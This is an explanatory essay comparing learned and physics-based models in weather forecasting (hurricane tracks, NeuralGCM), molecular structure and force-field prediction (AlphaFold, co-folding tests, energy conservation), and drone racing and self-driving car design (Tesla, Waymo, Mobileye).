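In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. The European and US physics-based ensembles had favoured a weaker, slower storm farther west and put landfall at least a day too late. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours and was also the closest on location. The learned ensembles that ECMWF and the US weather service run also predicted the track much better than their physics-based counterparts.

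Success on a single storm could be luck, but *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage across 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the location of about 90% of them better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did.

Learned models are less impressive on intensity. By September 2026, DeepMind's model was about level with the National Hurricane Center's official intensity forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases was better than both. ECMWF's learned model underestimated storm intensity so badly in 2025 that a simple forecast from past averages would have been more accurate. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that reduced the error to about a third in tests on the previous year's storms. The correction so far applies only to the model's single forecast, but professional forecasters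 rely more on the ensemble.

Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast also underestimated peak winds in the first days of a forecast, while the average error of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10%. Part of the cause may be the ERA5 training data, which underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Further training on ECMWF's live analyses did not remove the bias. More years of ERA5 would not help either, so an error in the training data can be as persistent as misspecification in a physical model.

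Nevertheless, the networks had learned a physical relationship that nobody built into them. Stronger cyclones usually have lower pressure at the centre, and FGN and GenCast reproduced this link once Chalumeau and colleagues allowed for errors in the wind and pressure values. This is especially notable for FGN, because its training scored each variable at each location separately.

Officials also need forecasts that do not shift every few hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but at first its forecasts shifted far more than the National Hurricane Center's. The center's forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steadier, because a large evacuation is hard to reverse.

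### NeuralGCM: physical winds and learned clouds

Zhang and colleagues suggest hybrid models as one way to improve forecasts of extremes, although their test did not include any. A prominent example is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It solves the standard equations for the large-scale movement of air, heat and moisture, and a neural network replaces the hand-tuned formulas for clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. If *x* is the state of the atmosphere,

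d*x*/d*t* = *physics*(*x*) + *network*(*x*)

The network sits inside the equations, like the learned growth rate in the fermentation model. It works on one vertical column of air at a time, and every column on Earth uses the same network. It can change the temperature or moisture within a column, but only the physical equations can carry heat or moisture from one column to the next.

Earlier researchers usually trained such a network separately and then inserted it into a physics-based model, which could make the combination unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the physical part so that they could train the network while it ran inside the model. They ran both parts together for up to five simulated days, compared the result with ERA5 and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

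For forecasts of one to three days, NeuralGCM's most detailed version was about as accurate as GraphCast. An ensemble version beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on almost every variable and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. GraphCast's errors tended to grow for dates further beyond its training years, but NeuralGCM's showed no clear increase over five years. NeuralGCM's forecasts were also less blurry than the purely learned models' forecasts, though still blurrier than HRES's. In a later study, *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), a version trained partly on satellite data predicted rainfall substantially better than ECMWF's ensemble.

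NeuralGCM is also fast for a model that solves physical equations. One version simulates 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours on a single specialised chip. In the same time, X-SHiELD, a very detailed US physics-based model, simulates 19 days on 13,824 processor cores. Much of this speed advantage comes from NeuralGCM's coarse grid, which is a drawback for anyone who needs local detail. Even its most detailed version has cells nearly three times as wide as GraphCast's, and the rainfall version is too coarse for most practical forecasting.

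The physical equations do not guarantee stability. Kochkov and colleagues started 37 two-year simulations, and 35 finished. Only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations finished. For the rainfall version, the researchers trained several models from different random starts and kept the most stable one.

NeuralGCM also has trouble with climates much warmer than today's. When Kochkov and colleagues raised sea-surface temperatures by 1 or 2 °C, the model reproduced some of the changes scientists expect, but at 4 °C its response was wrong. The equations for moving air still apply in a warmer world, but the network has to predict clouds in conditions absent from its training data.

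Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, later tested a newer version and averaged several runs. With seas up to 4 °C warmer, the model's global temperature and rainfall changed similarly to those in physics-based climate models, but its warming high in the atmosphere and its stratospheric winds differed. To keep the model stable, they fixed the average surface air pressure. This in effect keeps the total mass of air constant, which one might have expected the physical equations to guarantee.

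*Climate Physics Dynamic Matching* (Singh, Lavda and Kalousis, 2026) presents a smaller grey-box model. It fixes the equation for how wind carries heat and other quantities, and uses networks to learn the wind and a separate correction. The model was more accurate than two similar hybrids in forecasts up to 42 hours ahead. But this comparison reveals little about the value of structure, because the model's grid cells are about 600 kilometres wide and the paper does not compare it with GraphCast or HRES.

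### What the forecasting agencies run

ECMWF and the US weather service now run learned and physics-based models side by side. ECMWF's learned ensemble entered service in July 2025 and the US one in December 2025. Both agencies were still running their physics-based ensembles when Isaias struck in October 2026.

ECMWF is also extending its learned models to new tasks. *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and ocean surface together. In December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

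One reason to keep the physics-based models is that most learned ones need them to estimate the atmosphere's starting state. This may change, because in November 2026 ECMWF described bringing an experimental learned system that forecasts directly from observations into real-time use.

The April study's researchers also cite safety as a reason to keep both kinds of model. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying only on AI where the risks are high. The strongest evidence for this advice was the record heat of 2018 and 2020, but the newer ensembles have weakened that evidence. Hurricanes are now better evidence, because several learned models still underestimate their intensity.

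The earlier break-even formula assumes that people must choose one model, but a weather agency that can afford a supercomputer can run both and learn from experience which to trust for each task. It still needs a rule for when the two disagree. A forecaster who treated the physics-based ensembles as the safe choice for Isaias would have warned the wrong stretch of coast and told people there they had an extra day.

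## Molecular models: built-in geometry dropped and partly restored

Designers of molecular models built in some physics, took it out and have since put part of it back, whereas learned weather models such as GraphCast never had any built in. Google DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 around the geometry of proteins, then removed most of that geometry from AlphaFold 3. This let AlphaFold 3 handle many more kinds of molecule. Chemists have tried a similar simplification in neural networks that simulate moving atoms, but the evidence for keeping the structure is much stronger there.

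### Rotation and energy

Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom of a water molecule, and the force on one hydrogen atom points east. If someone gives the whole molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the force must point north, with the same strength. A model that behaves this way for every rotation is equivariant. If *x* is the positions of the atoms, *g* a rotation and *f* the model,

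*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

Designers can build rotational symmetry into the network's architecture, which makes it a hard constraint. They can also train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of its examples (data augmentation), which makes the symmetry a soft constraint.

A second rule concerns energy. The forces between atoms are the downhill slope of a single energy function *E*:

*F* = −∂*E*/∂*x*

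A force field with this property is conservative, meaning that the forces add no net energy when the atoms move along any path and return to where they started.

A model's forces can be equivariant under rotation without conserving energy. For example, the force at each point (*x*, *y*) on a flat surface could be (−*y*, *x*), which pushes anticlockwise around the centre. Rotating the surface rotates the forces with it, so the field is equivariant. But a particle that travels once anticlockwise around a circle of radius *r* gains 2π*r*² of energy and ends up where it began. These forces therefore can't be the slope of any energy function, and a simulation that used them would create energy from nothing.

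### The geometry in AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids and the sequences of related proteins. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

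The last stage of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle whose position and orientation define its frame. All the triangles start in the same place, and the network moves them into position over several rounds. To work out how two amino acids should affect each other, it generates points in each one's frame and measures the distances between them, which stay the same however the protein turns. It also expresses each movement in the triangle's own frame, as a person might say "two steps forward" instead of "two steps north". The final structure therefore rotates correctly whatever weights the network learns.

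The bonds between neighbouring amino acids have no such guarantee. Jumper and colleagues let the triangles move independently so that the network could adjust one part of the chain without disturbing the rest. They penalised broken bonds late in training, and afterwards used a conventional physics program to shift the atoms until the bonds were right. This last step removed impossible details but did not make the overall shape more accurate.

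### Loose atoms in AlphaFold 3

Frames suit amino acids, but drug molecules have no standard triangle of atoms to define them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, wanted one model for proteins, DNA, RNA, drugs and ions. They had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's last stage reduced accuracy only modestly. Keeping the frames would have made a general model complicated, and AlphaFold 2's penalties for chemically implausible structures had needed careful tuning.

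They replaced the frames with diffusion, a method also common in image generators. During training, they add random noise to the atoms' positions, and the network learns to recover the true positions. With a little noise it learns the details of bonds, and with a lot it learns the overall shape. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. This part of the network doesn't guarantee equivariance, so training includes random rotations and shifts.

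AlphaFold 3 handles nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures. It was substantially more accurate than specialised tools in all but one of the categories tested. It predicted how drugs fit into proteins better than standard programs did, even though those programs were given the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 was not. The earlier built-in geometry had limited capability mainly by restricting the range of molecules the model could handle.

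Abramson and colleagues also report errors that a chemist would not make:

- Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. On a benchmark of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong handedness, although the model received correct reference structures and the team marked down wrong-handed predictions when choosing among its attempts.
- Atoms sometimes overlap, and in extreme cases whole chains lie on top of each other.
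- Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the model may invent a plausible one. The team greatly reduced this by training on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which draws such stretches as long loose loops. AlphaFold 3 thus owes some of its reliability to a model with more built-in structure.

Equivariance would not have prevented the handedness errors, since no rotation turns a handed molecule into its mirror image. AlphaFold 2 learned handedness mainly from its training loss, which compared predicted and true atom positions relative to each residue's local frame.

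### Ruined binding sites

Drug designers need to know where a small molecule, or ligand, will sit on a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein and the ligand together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) by damaging the place where the ligand binds.

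Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the charged groups that hold ATP in place. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the binding pocket. A third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

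With glycine, all four models left ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, some moved it, but all were still biased towards the original pocket, and two left it entirely inside. Several predictions had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physics-based simulations. ATP was bound to the natural enzyme 61% of the time, to the glycine version 42% of the time, and to the other two altered versions none of the time. The glycine test is therefore weak evidence against the models, because ATP may well still bind to that version, but the other two tests are much stronger evidence.

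The problem also appeared in other proteins. When the researchers made the same changes to 285 protein–ligand pairs, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in the same position in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. The model's confidence score did little to flag these errors. Among predictions that scored above 80, between 42% and 52% placed the ligand in its original position after the changes, compared with 78% before them.

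The researchers also altered the ligands, adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which should gradually stop it binding to its enzyme. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues count as the right response. But in their simulations, glucose was still bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1 apparently reacted too early. Boltz-1 reacted too late, still placing the sugar near the pocket even with every possible methyl group added.

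Masters and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the models' inputs. Most co-folding models rely heavily on related proteins from a database, and changing 11 amino acids in a long chain hardly affects which ones the search finds, so the network receives almost the same input as before. The heating models that ignored the heater had a similar fault, because the weather data already contained most of the information they needed.

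Later work on Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 that adds predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, suggests the same. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, from February 2026, found that Boltz-2 was better at identifying molecules that bind when those molecules resembled ones in its training data.

### Physical rules at prediction time

One remedy corrects the model's output as it forms, without changing the trained network. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) add simple physical penalties during denoising to push atoms away from overlaps and wrong handedness. They report that this fixes almost all such errors without reducing accuracy, though it takes extra memory and time. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) presents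 a faster method that enforces the physical rules during both training and prediction. It needs two denoising steps where Boltz-1 uses 200, and runs about ten times faster than the models it was compared with.

These methods rule out impossible structures, but they can still put a ligand in the wrong place. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, from August 2026, examined 253 Boltz predictions for a large family of drug targets. The ligand was close to its measured position in 114 of them and in the wrong pocket in 55. The researchers tried to correct only the other 84, using physics-based docking, because most docking programs have to be told which pocket to use.

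The accuracy of binding-strength predictions is also in dispute. The *Boltz-2* paper reported in 2025 that the model approached the accuracy of slow physics-based calculations on a standard benchmark. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, from July 2026, compared the model with a different physics-based method on two large sets of compounds and found only weak to moderate agreement, with no correlation among the top 100 compounds. The physics-based method also makes errors, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with laboratory measurements would be.

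Genesis Molecular AI has gone further and put equivariance back into the network. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-folding model that has an equivariant diffusion module and is also trained on rotated examples. On a public benchmark, 85.2% of Pearl's predictions were accurate and physically valid, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, taking the best of five attempts from each model. Almost all of Pearl's accurate predictions passed the physical checks.

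But Genesis also trained Pearl on a large set of artificial protein–ligand structures made with physics-based methods, and changed how the model uses known structures as templates, so the comparison doesn't show how much equivariance contributed. Dobles and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of artificial data, so some of the benefit probably came from physics in the training data. Dow's engineers similarly trained their reactor network on a chemical model.

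### Forces without an energy function

AlphaFold predicts a single static structure. To study how a material melts or conducts heat, chemists simulate its atoms in motion, which requires calculating the force on every atom thousands or millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations are usually too slow for this, so researchers train neural networks to approximate their results.

A conservative network predicts the energy and then differentiates it to get the forces. This typically takes two to three times as long as predicting the forces directly, and training takes about three times as long. Several recent models therefore predict the forces directly.

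In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained two versions of one network design on liquid water, one that derived forces from an energy function and one that predicted them directly. Neither version had rotational symmetry built in, so the comparison isolates the effect of the energy function. The direct version's force errors were about 30% larger, which might be acceptable given its speed. However, in a simulation of isolated water, where the temperature should stay roughly constant, it heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and simulations often cover hundreds of picoseconds. A general-purpose direct model called ORB heated the water ten times faster, although it had not been trained on this data.

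The violation behind this was tiny, at 0.004 on a scale from 0 (perfectly conservative forces) to 1 (forces with no conservative part). But the direct water model's errors added energy step after step, and nothing removed it.

Chemists can add a thermostat that keeps adjusting the atoms' speeds to hold the simulation's temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues found that a thermostat strong enough to control the heating made the molecules spread up to five times more slowly, so the simulation had to run longer and the speed advantage disappeared. With ORB, a gentler thermostat that adjusts all the atoms together kept the average temperature within about a degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

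A network can learn about rotation from rotated copies of its training examples, but augmentation can't teach it energy conservation, which depends on how the force on each atom changes when any other atom moves. Checking this fully for *N* atoms takes up to 3*N* extra calculations, so even using the check as a training penalty requires a lot of computation. Bigi and colleagues expect violations of energy conservation to shrink as models become more accurate, since the true forces are conservative.

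The paper's solution is to train one network to predict both direct and conservative forces. The simulation uses the fast direct forces at most steps and corrects them with the conservative forces every eighth step. Its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and it ran only about 20% slower than one using direct forces alone.

### Good test scores, bad simulations

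In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) asked why models with low test errors often predict physical properties badly. The table compares their model, eSEN, with three others. Each was trained on all or part of the same collection of materials.

| Model | Forces come from an energy function | Score for finding stable materials (higher is better) | Error in thermal conductivity (lower is better) |
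|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | Yes | 0.831 | 0.340 |
| EquiformerV2 | No | 0.815 | 1.676 |
| ORB v2 | No | 0.765 | 1.725 |
| MACE-MP-0 | Yes | 0.669 | 0.647 |

EquiformerV2 did better than MACE in the third column, but its error on thermal conductivity was more than twice as large. Thermal conductivity depends on how the forces change as atoms vibrate. EquiformerV2 is equivariant, but that symmetry did not make up for not deriving its forces from an energy function.

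Fu and colleagues then changed eSEN one feature at a time. On inorganic materials, the direct and conservative versions had nearly the same force error (43.6 and 44.0 in the paper's units), but the direct version's energy drifted badly in simulations. On organic molecules, the direct version did much worse even on the ordinary test, with an error of 11.0 against 6.4 for the conservative version.

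An energy function guarantees that a model conserves energy only if the function is smooth. To save time, some designers let each atom interact only with a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. When an atom moves slightly, one neighbour can replace another among the nearest, and the predicted energy jumps. This shortcut barely changed eSEN's test error, but energy was no longer conserved in simulations.

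Among models that conserved energy in simulation, a lower test error usually meant better predictions of physical properties. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest first running a simulation to check that a model conserves energy, and trusting its test error only if it does. They also found that training eSEN on direct forces first and switching to conservative forces later cut training time by 40% and gave a slightly better model. By 2025, both groups had settled on direct forces to save time and an energy function as the standard for the final result.

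### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a well-known general case for leaving structure out. It argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, others overtake them by scaling up search or learning. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

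Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, because the complexity of the world is endless. That reason fits rotation poorly, since three numbers specify a rotation completely. Sutton also acknowledges that successful computer vision networks kept convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, so when an object moves, the filter's response moves with it, a property called equivariance to shifts.

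AlphaFold 3 fits Sutton's argument well, but the force fields fit it badly, perhaps because rotational symmetry is easier to learn from examples than energy conservation. It is still unclear whether building in rotational symmetry is worthwhile when data and computing power are plentiful.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this with colliding objects instead of molecules. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and hit each other. A network had to predict the objects' positions from their positions at the two previous moments. They compared a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, with an equivariant one, training them with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

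When data was scarce, the equivariant network was far better than an ordinary one trained without data augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap if training made thousands of passes through the data. When data was practically unlimited, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every computing budget. According to its fitted curve, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

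Counting operations overstates the equivariant network's advantage, so the result is weaker evidence against Sutton's view of symmetries than it appears. The network's software used the hardware less efficiently, and Brehmer and colleagues say that two models with the same operation count could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time. That could cancel most of the advantage until somebody writes better software.

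The trend with scale is also uncertain. The fitted curves are

standard error = 1.03 / *C*^0.268

equivariant error = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

where *C* is the number of operations. The ratio between them falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and if the curves continued they would meet near 10²⁷ operations. The two exponents are within each other's margin of error, however, so the curves may never meet. The largest budget in the experiment was about a millionth of what the biggest language models of the time used.

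The standard transformer also had some built-in knowledge. Both networks ignored the order in which the pieces of an object were listed, and both had to move each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that had substantially improved accuracy in early trials. The experiment therefore measures, on a single task, the value of adding one more symmetry to a model that already had some structure.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that a network's size, data and training method can affect how well it learns a symmetry more than its design does. But every type of network it examined was less equivariant on new data than on its training data. The gap persisted on data from outside the training conditions, where a designer would most want the symmetry to be guaranteed.

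## Drone racing and self-driving cars: separate modules or one network

Designers of molecular models build in symmetries and energy functions, while engineers of drones and cars more often divide the work among modules. *The Bitter Lesson* implies that a single network that learns the whole task should eventually do better. A single network already does better in drone racing, and a controlled experiment shows why. Cars are harder to judge because the leading companies disagree and their safety records come from very different conditions.

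### Planning a path or learning the race

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers for a small racing drone that had to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. Two of them used optimal control, which calculates commands from a mathematical model of the drone:

- Trajectory tracking starts with a computer spending hours on finding the fastest possible flight. The result is a timetable of where the drone should be, and how fast it should be moving, at every instant. In the air, model predictive control (the method that polymer plants use) keeps the drone as close as it can to this timetable.
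- Contouring control follows a path without a timetable. It keeps recalculating how to move along the path quickly without straying far from it.

The third controller was a small neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulator, with no planned path.

All three relied on the same simple model, which treats the drone as a rigid body. The researchers tested them in a simulation of that model, in a second simulation with realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions.

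| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planned flights were slightly faster in the simple simulation, which differed from the model only in a short delay and random changes in thrust and drag. But the fastest flight uses all the motors' thrust, leaving none to correct errors. A real battery's voltage drops at high speed, so the motors lose thrust. With trajectory tracking, the real drone crashed immediately after launch.

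Earlier researchers had made both planning methods work by slowing the drone down. With a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking succeeded on every real flight, at 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control took 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned it at the track. Making the planning methods dependable added about 8% to 14% to lap time. That difference is decisive in a race, but an operator delivering parcels might prefer the slower version, because the learned controller still failed on 15% of its real flights in this comparison.

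### Why the timetable got in the way

The learned controller could have won because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser, or because the controller had a better goal. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues trained a network to follow the same timetable as the planning method. The network followed the timetable less closely than model predictive control did and also failed in the realistic simulation, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser.

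They then used the same learning algorithm with a different goal. At each step the network received

reward = (previous distance to the gate) − (current distance to the gate) − (a small penalty for fast rotation)

A drone that moves from 10 to 9.6 metres away earns 0.4 points, minus the penalty. It loses 10 points for crashing and earns 10 for finishing the race. This network passed every gate in both simulations.

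If a weak battery leaves the drone half a metre behind schedule, the tracking controller tries to catch up with a point that is moving faster than the drone can now fly, and it may cut a corner and hit a gate. The other network is rewarded for progress regardless of any schedule, so it heads for the gate from wherever the drone is. It also learned to pass closer to the middle of each gate, which leaves more room for error.

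Song and colleagues conclude that the split between planning and tracking limited optimal control. The planner converts the goal of getting through the gates quickly into a schedule of positions and times, and the tracking module cannot detect when following that schedule no longer serves the goal. Contouring control, which keeps the path but drops the schedule, did better than trajectory tracking in every test, as this explanation predicts. The result counts against a rigid interface between the modules, and a planner fast enough to redo the full calculation in flight might avoid much of the problem.

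### The physics that stayed

The learned controller still depended on a physical model, because it was trained entirely in a simulator that used the rigid-body equations. The team measured the real drone carefully, simulated the delay in its response, and randomly varied the drag and thrust so that the network would not rely on exact values. In flight, a conventional low-level controller carried out the network's commands for thrust and rotation, and a motion-capture system with 36 cameras gave the network the drone's nearly exact position. With a more powerful drone, the network outraced three champion human pilots, but the pilots did not have the motion-capture data.

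Engineers can therefore keep physics in the vehicle model and still let the controller learn freely. Zhou and Köhler (2026), in *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, show what the physics contributes to the model. Using recordings from a real autonomous racing car, they compared how well models predicted the car's forward speed and rate of turning one step ahead. The physical model combines equations of motion with a standard tyre-force formula and has 16 unknown constants. The errors below are mean squared errors in ten-thousandths.

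| Model | Error in training | Error on new data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 3.2 | 32.5 | 3 minutes |
| Physical model | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2 h 50 min |
| Physical model with a learned correction to the forces | 2.9 | 2.8 | 23 h 40 min |
| Physical model whose constants a network keeps updating | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4 minutes |

The black box fitted its training data better than the plain physical model but was about eight times worse on new data. It also used a different training method, so the lack of physics may not explain the whole gap.

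Zhou and Köhler call only the third model grey-box, but by the usual definition the fourth is one too, since people fixed its equations and a network supplies the constants. The fourth model was the most accurate, probably because a real car's behaviour changes during a run. However, its constants may not match the car's true physical values. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true values, this method's estimates started within 5% of them and ended up off by 162% on average. Zhou and Köhler's own method, applied to the plain physical model, was off by 7.5%. They tested only predictions, so we don't yet know how much a controller would gain from training on the better models.

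### Modules in a car

Early self-driving cars divided the work as the planned drone did, but into more stages. A perception module turned sensor data into a list of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that programmers decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A prediction module estimated where each object would go, a planner chose a path that avoided them, and a control module steered the car along it.

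Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), still had many of these stages in 2023, although neural networks handled most of the processing. Ashok Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, described networks that output lanes, occupied space, and the shapes, speeds and predicted paths of nearby vehicles.

Engineers can test each stage separately before release. They can count how many pedestrians the perception module misses in recorded drives, compare predicted paths with actual ones, and give the planner invented objects to avoid. After a crash with a cyclist, for example, they can use the log to help find out whether the cyclist was missing from the list of objects, the predicted path was wrong, or the planner chose a bad action despite having correct information.

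But a car with inspectable modules can still drive very badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source modular system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware is a shared starting point for developers, so these results are a poor guide to how the best commercial systems perform.

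The interfaces between modules also lose information. In the 2023 talk, Elluswamy gave the example of a network that assigns a 60% probability to a road having one lane and 40% to it having two. Reporting the average of 1.4 lanes would be useless, so Tesla's network picked one complete answer. But a planner that receives only "one lane" has no information about the 40% probability of two lanes.

### Tesla's single network

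Tesla replaced this arrangement in 2024. For city streets, a single end-to-end network replaced over 300,000 lines of code, according to release notes reported in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Tesla made the same change for highway driving at the end of September, Fortune (2025) reports.

Elluswamy (2025) says in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that Tesla had used explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. But it was hard to specify what people want from a driver. If a puddle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is empty, most people drive round it. A programmer would have to set one penalty for the splash and another for crossing the centre line, for every speed and road. A network that learns from human driving can learn the trade-off without anyone specifying it. This resembles the drone result, where the intermediate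 instruction was also a poor substitute for the real goal.

The network has to reduce about two billion inputs, from 30 seconds of video and other data, to two numbers for steering and acceleration. Elluswamy acknowledges that it could learn spurious correlations. The heating networks had far fewer inputs and still learned to ignore the heater. Tesla tries to prevent such shortcuts by searching its customers' driving for rare events and training on those.

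Before release, engineers can run the network in a simulator that is itself a neural network. They can also replay old failures. Elluswamy showed a case where an earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian and a newer one moved aside sooner. These tests cover only a sample of situations, so they don't show what the network does in situations nobody has tried.

The same network can also mark objects, road edges and traffic lights, or explain a decision in words. The steering need not depend on these side outputs, so the network could mark a pedestrian correctly and still steer towards that person. Elluswamy's claim that producing them "gives some guarantees" about safety is therefore too strong. After a crash, the outputs may show that the network missed a vehicle, but if it marked the vehicle correctly, engineers would still have to find out why the car did not brake.

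### Waymo's explicit objects and final check

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has also replaced many specialised modules with a few large networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts of the system. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The second, a vision-language model, processes images and text to help with unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

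These parts exchange learned vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no set meaning. The system also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Training adjusts all the parts together, with error signals passing from the proposed path back to the sensor network. In an interview recounted by Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said that "end-to-end" describes this way of training and that a system with modules can use it too.

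Waymo's engineers can check the list of objects against what was really in a scene, both in tests and after a crash. They can also build simulations from the explicit objects. But the part that proposes the path also receives the learned vectors, so a correct list does not guarantee a sensible path. The Swiss heating model's designers could guarantee its signs only by withholding the heating power from the black-box module. Waymo deliberately does not withhold the learned vectors. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient to make a good driver.

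Any guarantee therefore has to come from a separate layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it, much as a simple backup controller can override a complex one in an aircraft. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but also as AI-based. A fixed limit on braking distance would be a hard constraint, unlike a learned judgement about collision risk. Waymo does not say in the post which checks are fixed and which are learned, or how often the layer intervenes.

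Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Neither the company's post nor the interview in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives test results to support this. Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour a company with its long head start.

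The two designs may be more similar than either company suggests. Understanding AI observes that without the sensor-fusion part, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's. Wayve, a start-up that also promotes a single network, shows a "safety expert" subsystem in its own diagram.

### Mobileye's distance rule

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, builds in structure as explicit rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published them in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules turn principles such as "don't hit the car in front" and "don't cut in recklessly" into formulas. Learned software can propose a manoeuvre, but the car should carry it out only if the formulas allow it.

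The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

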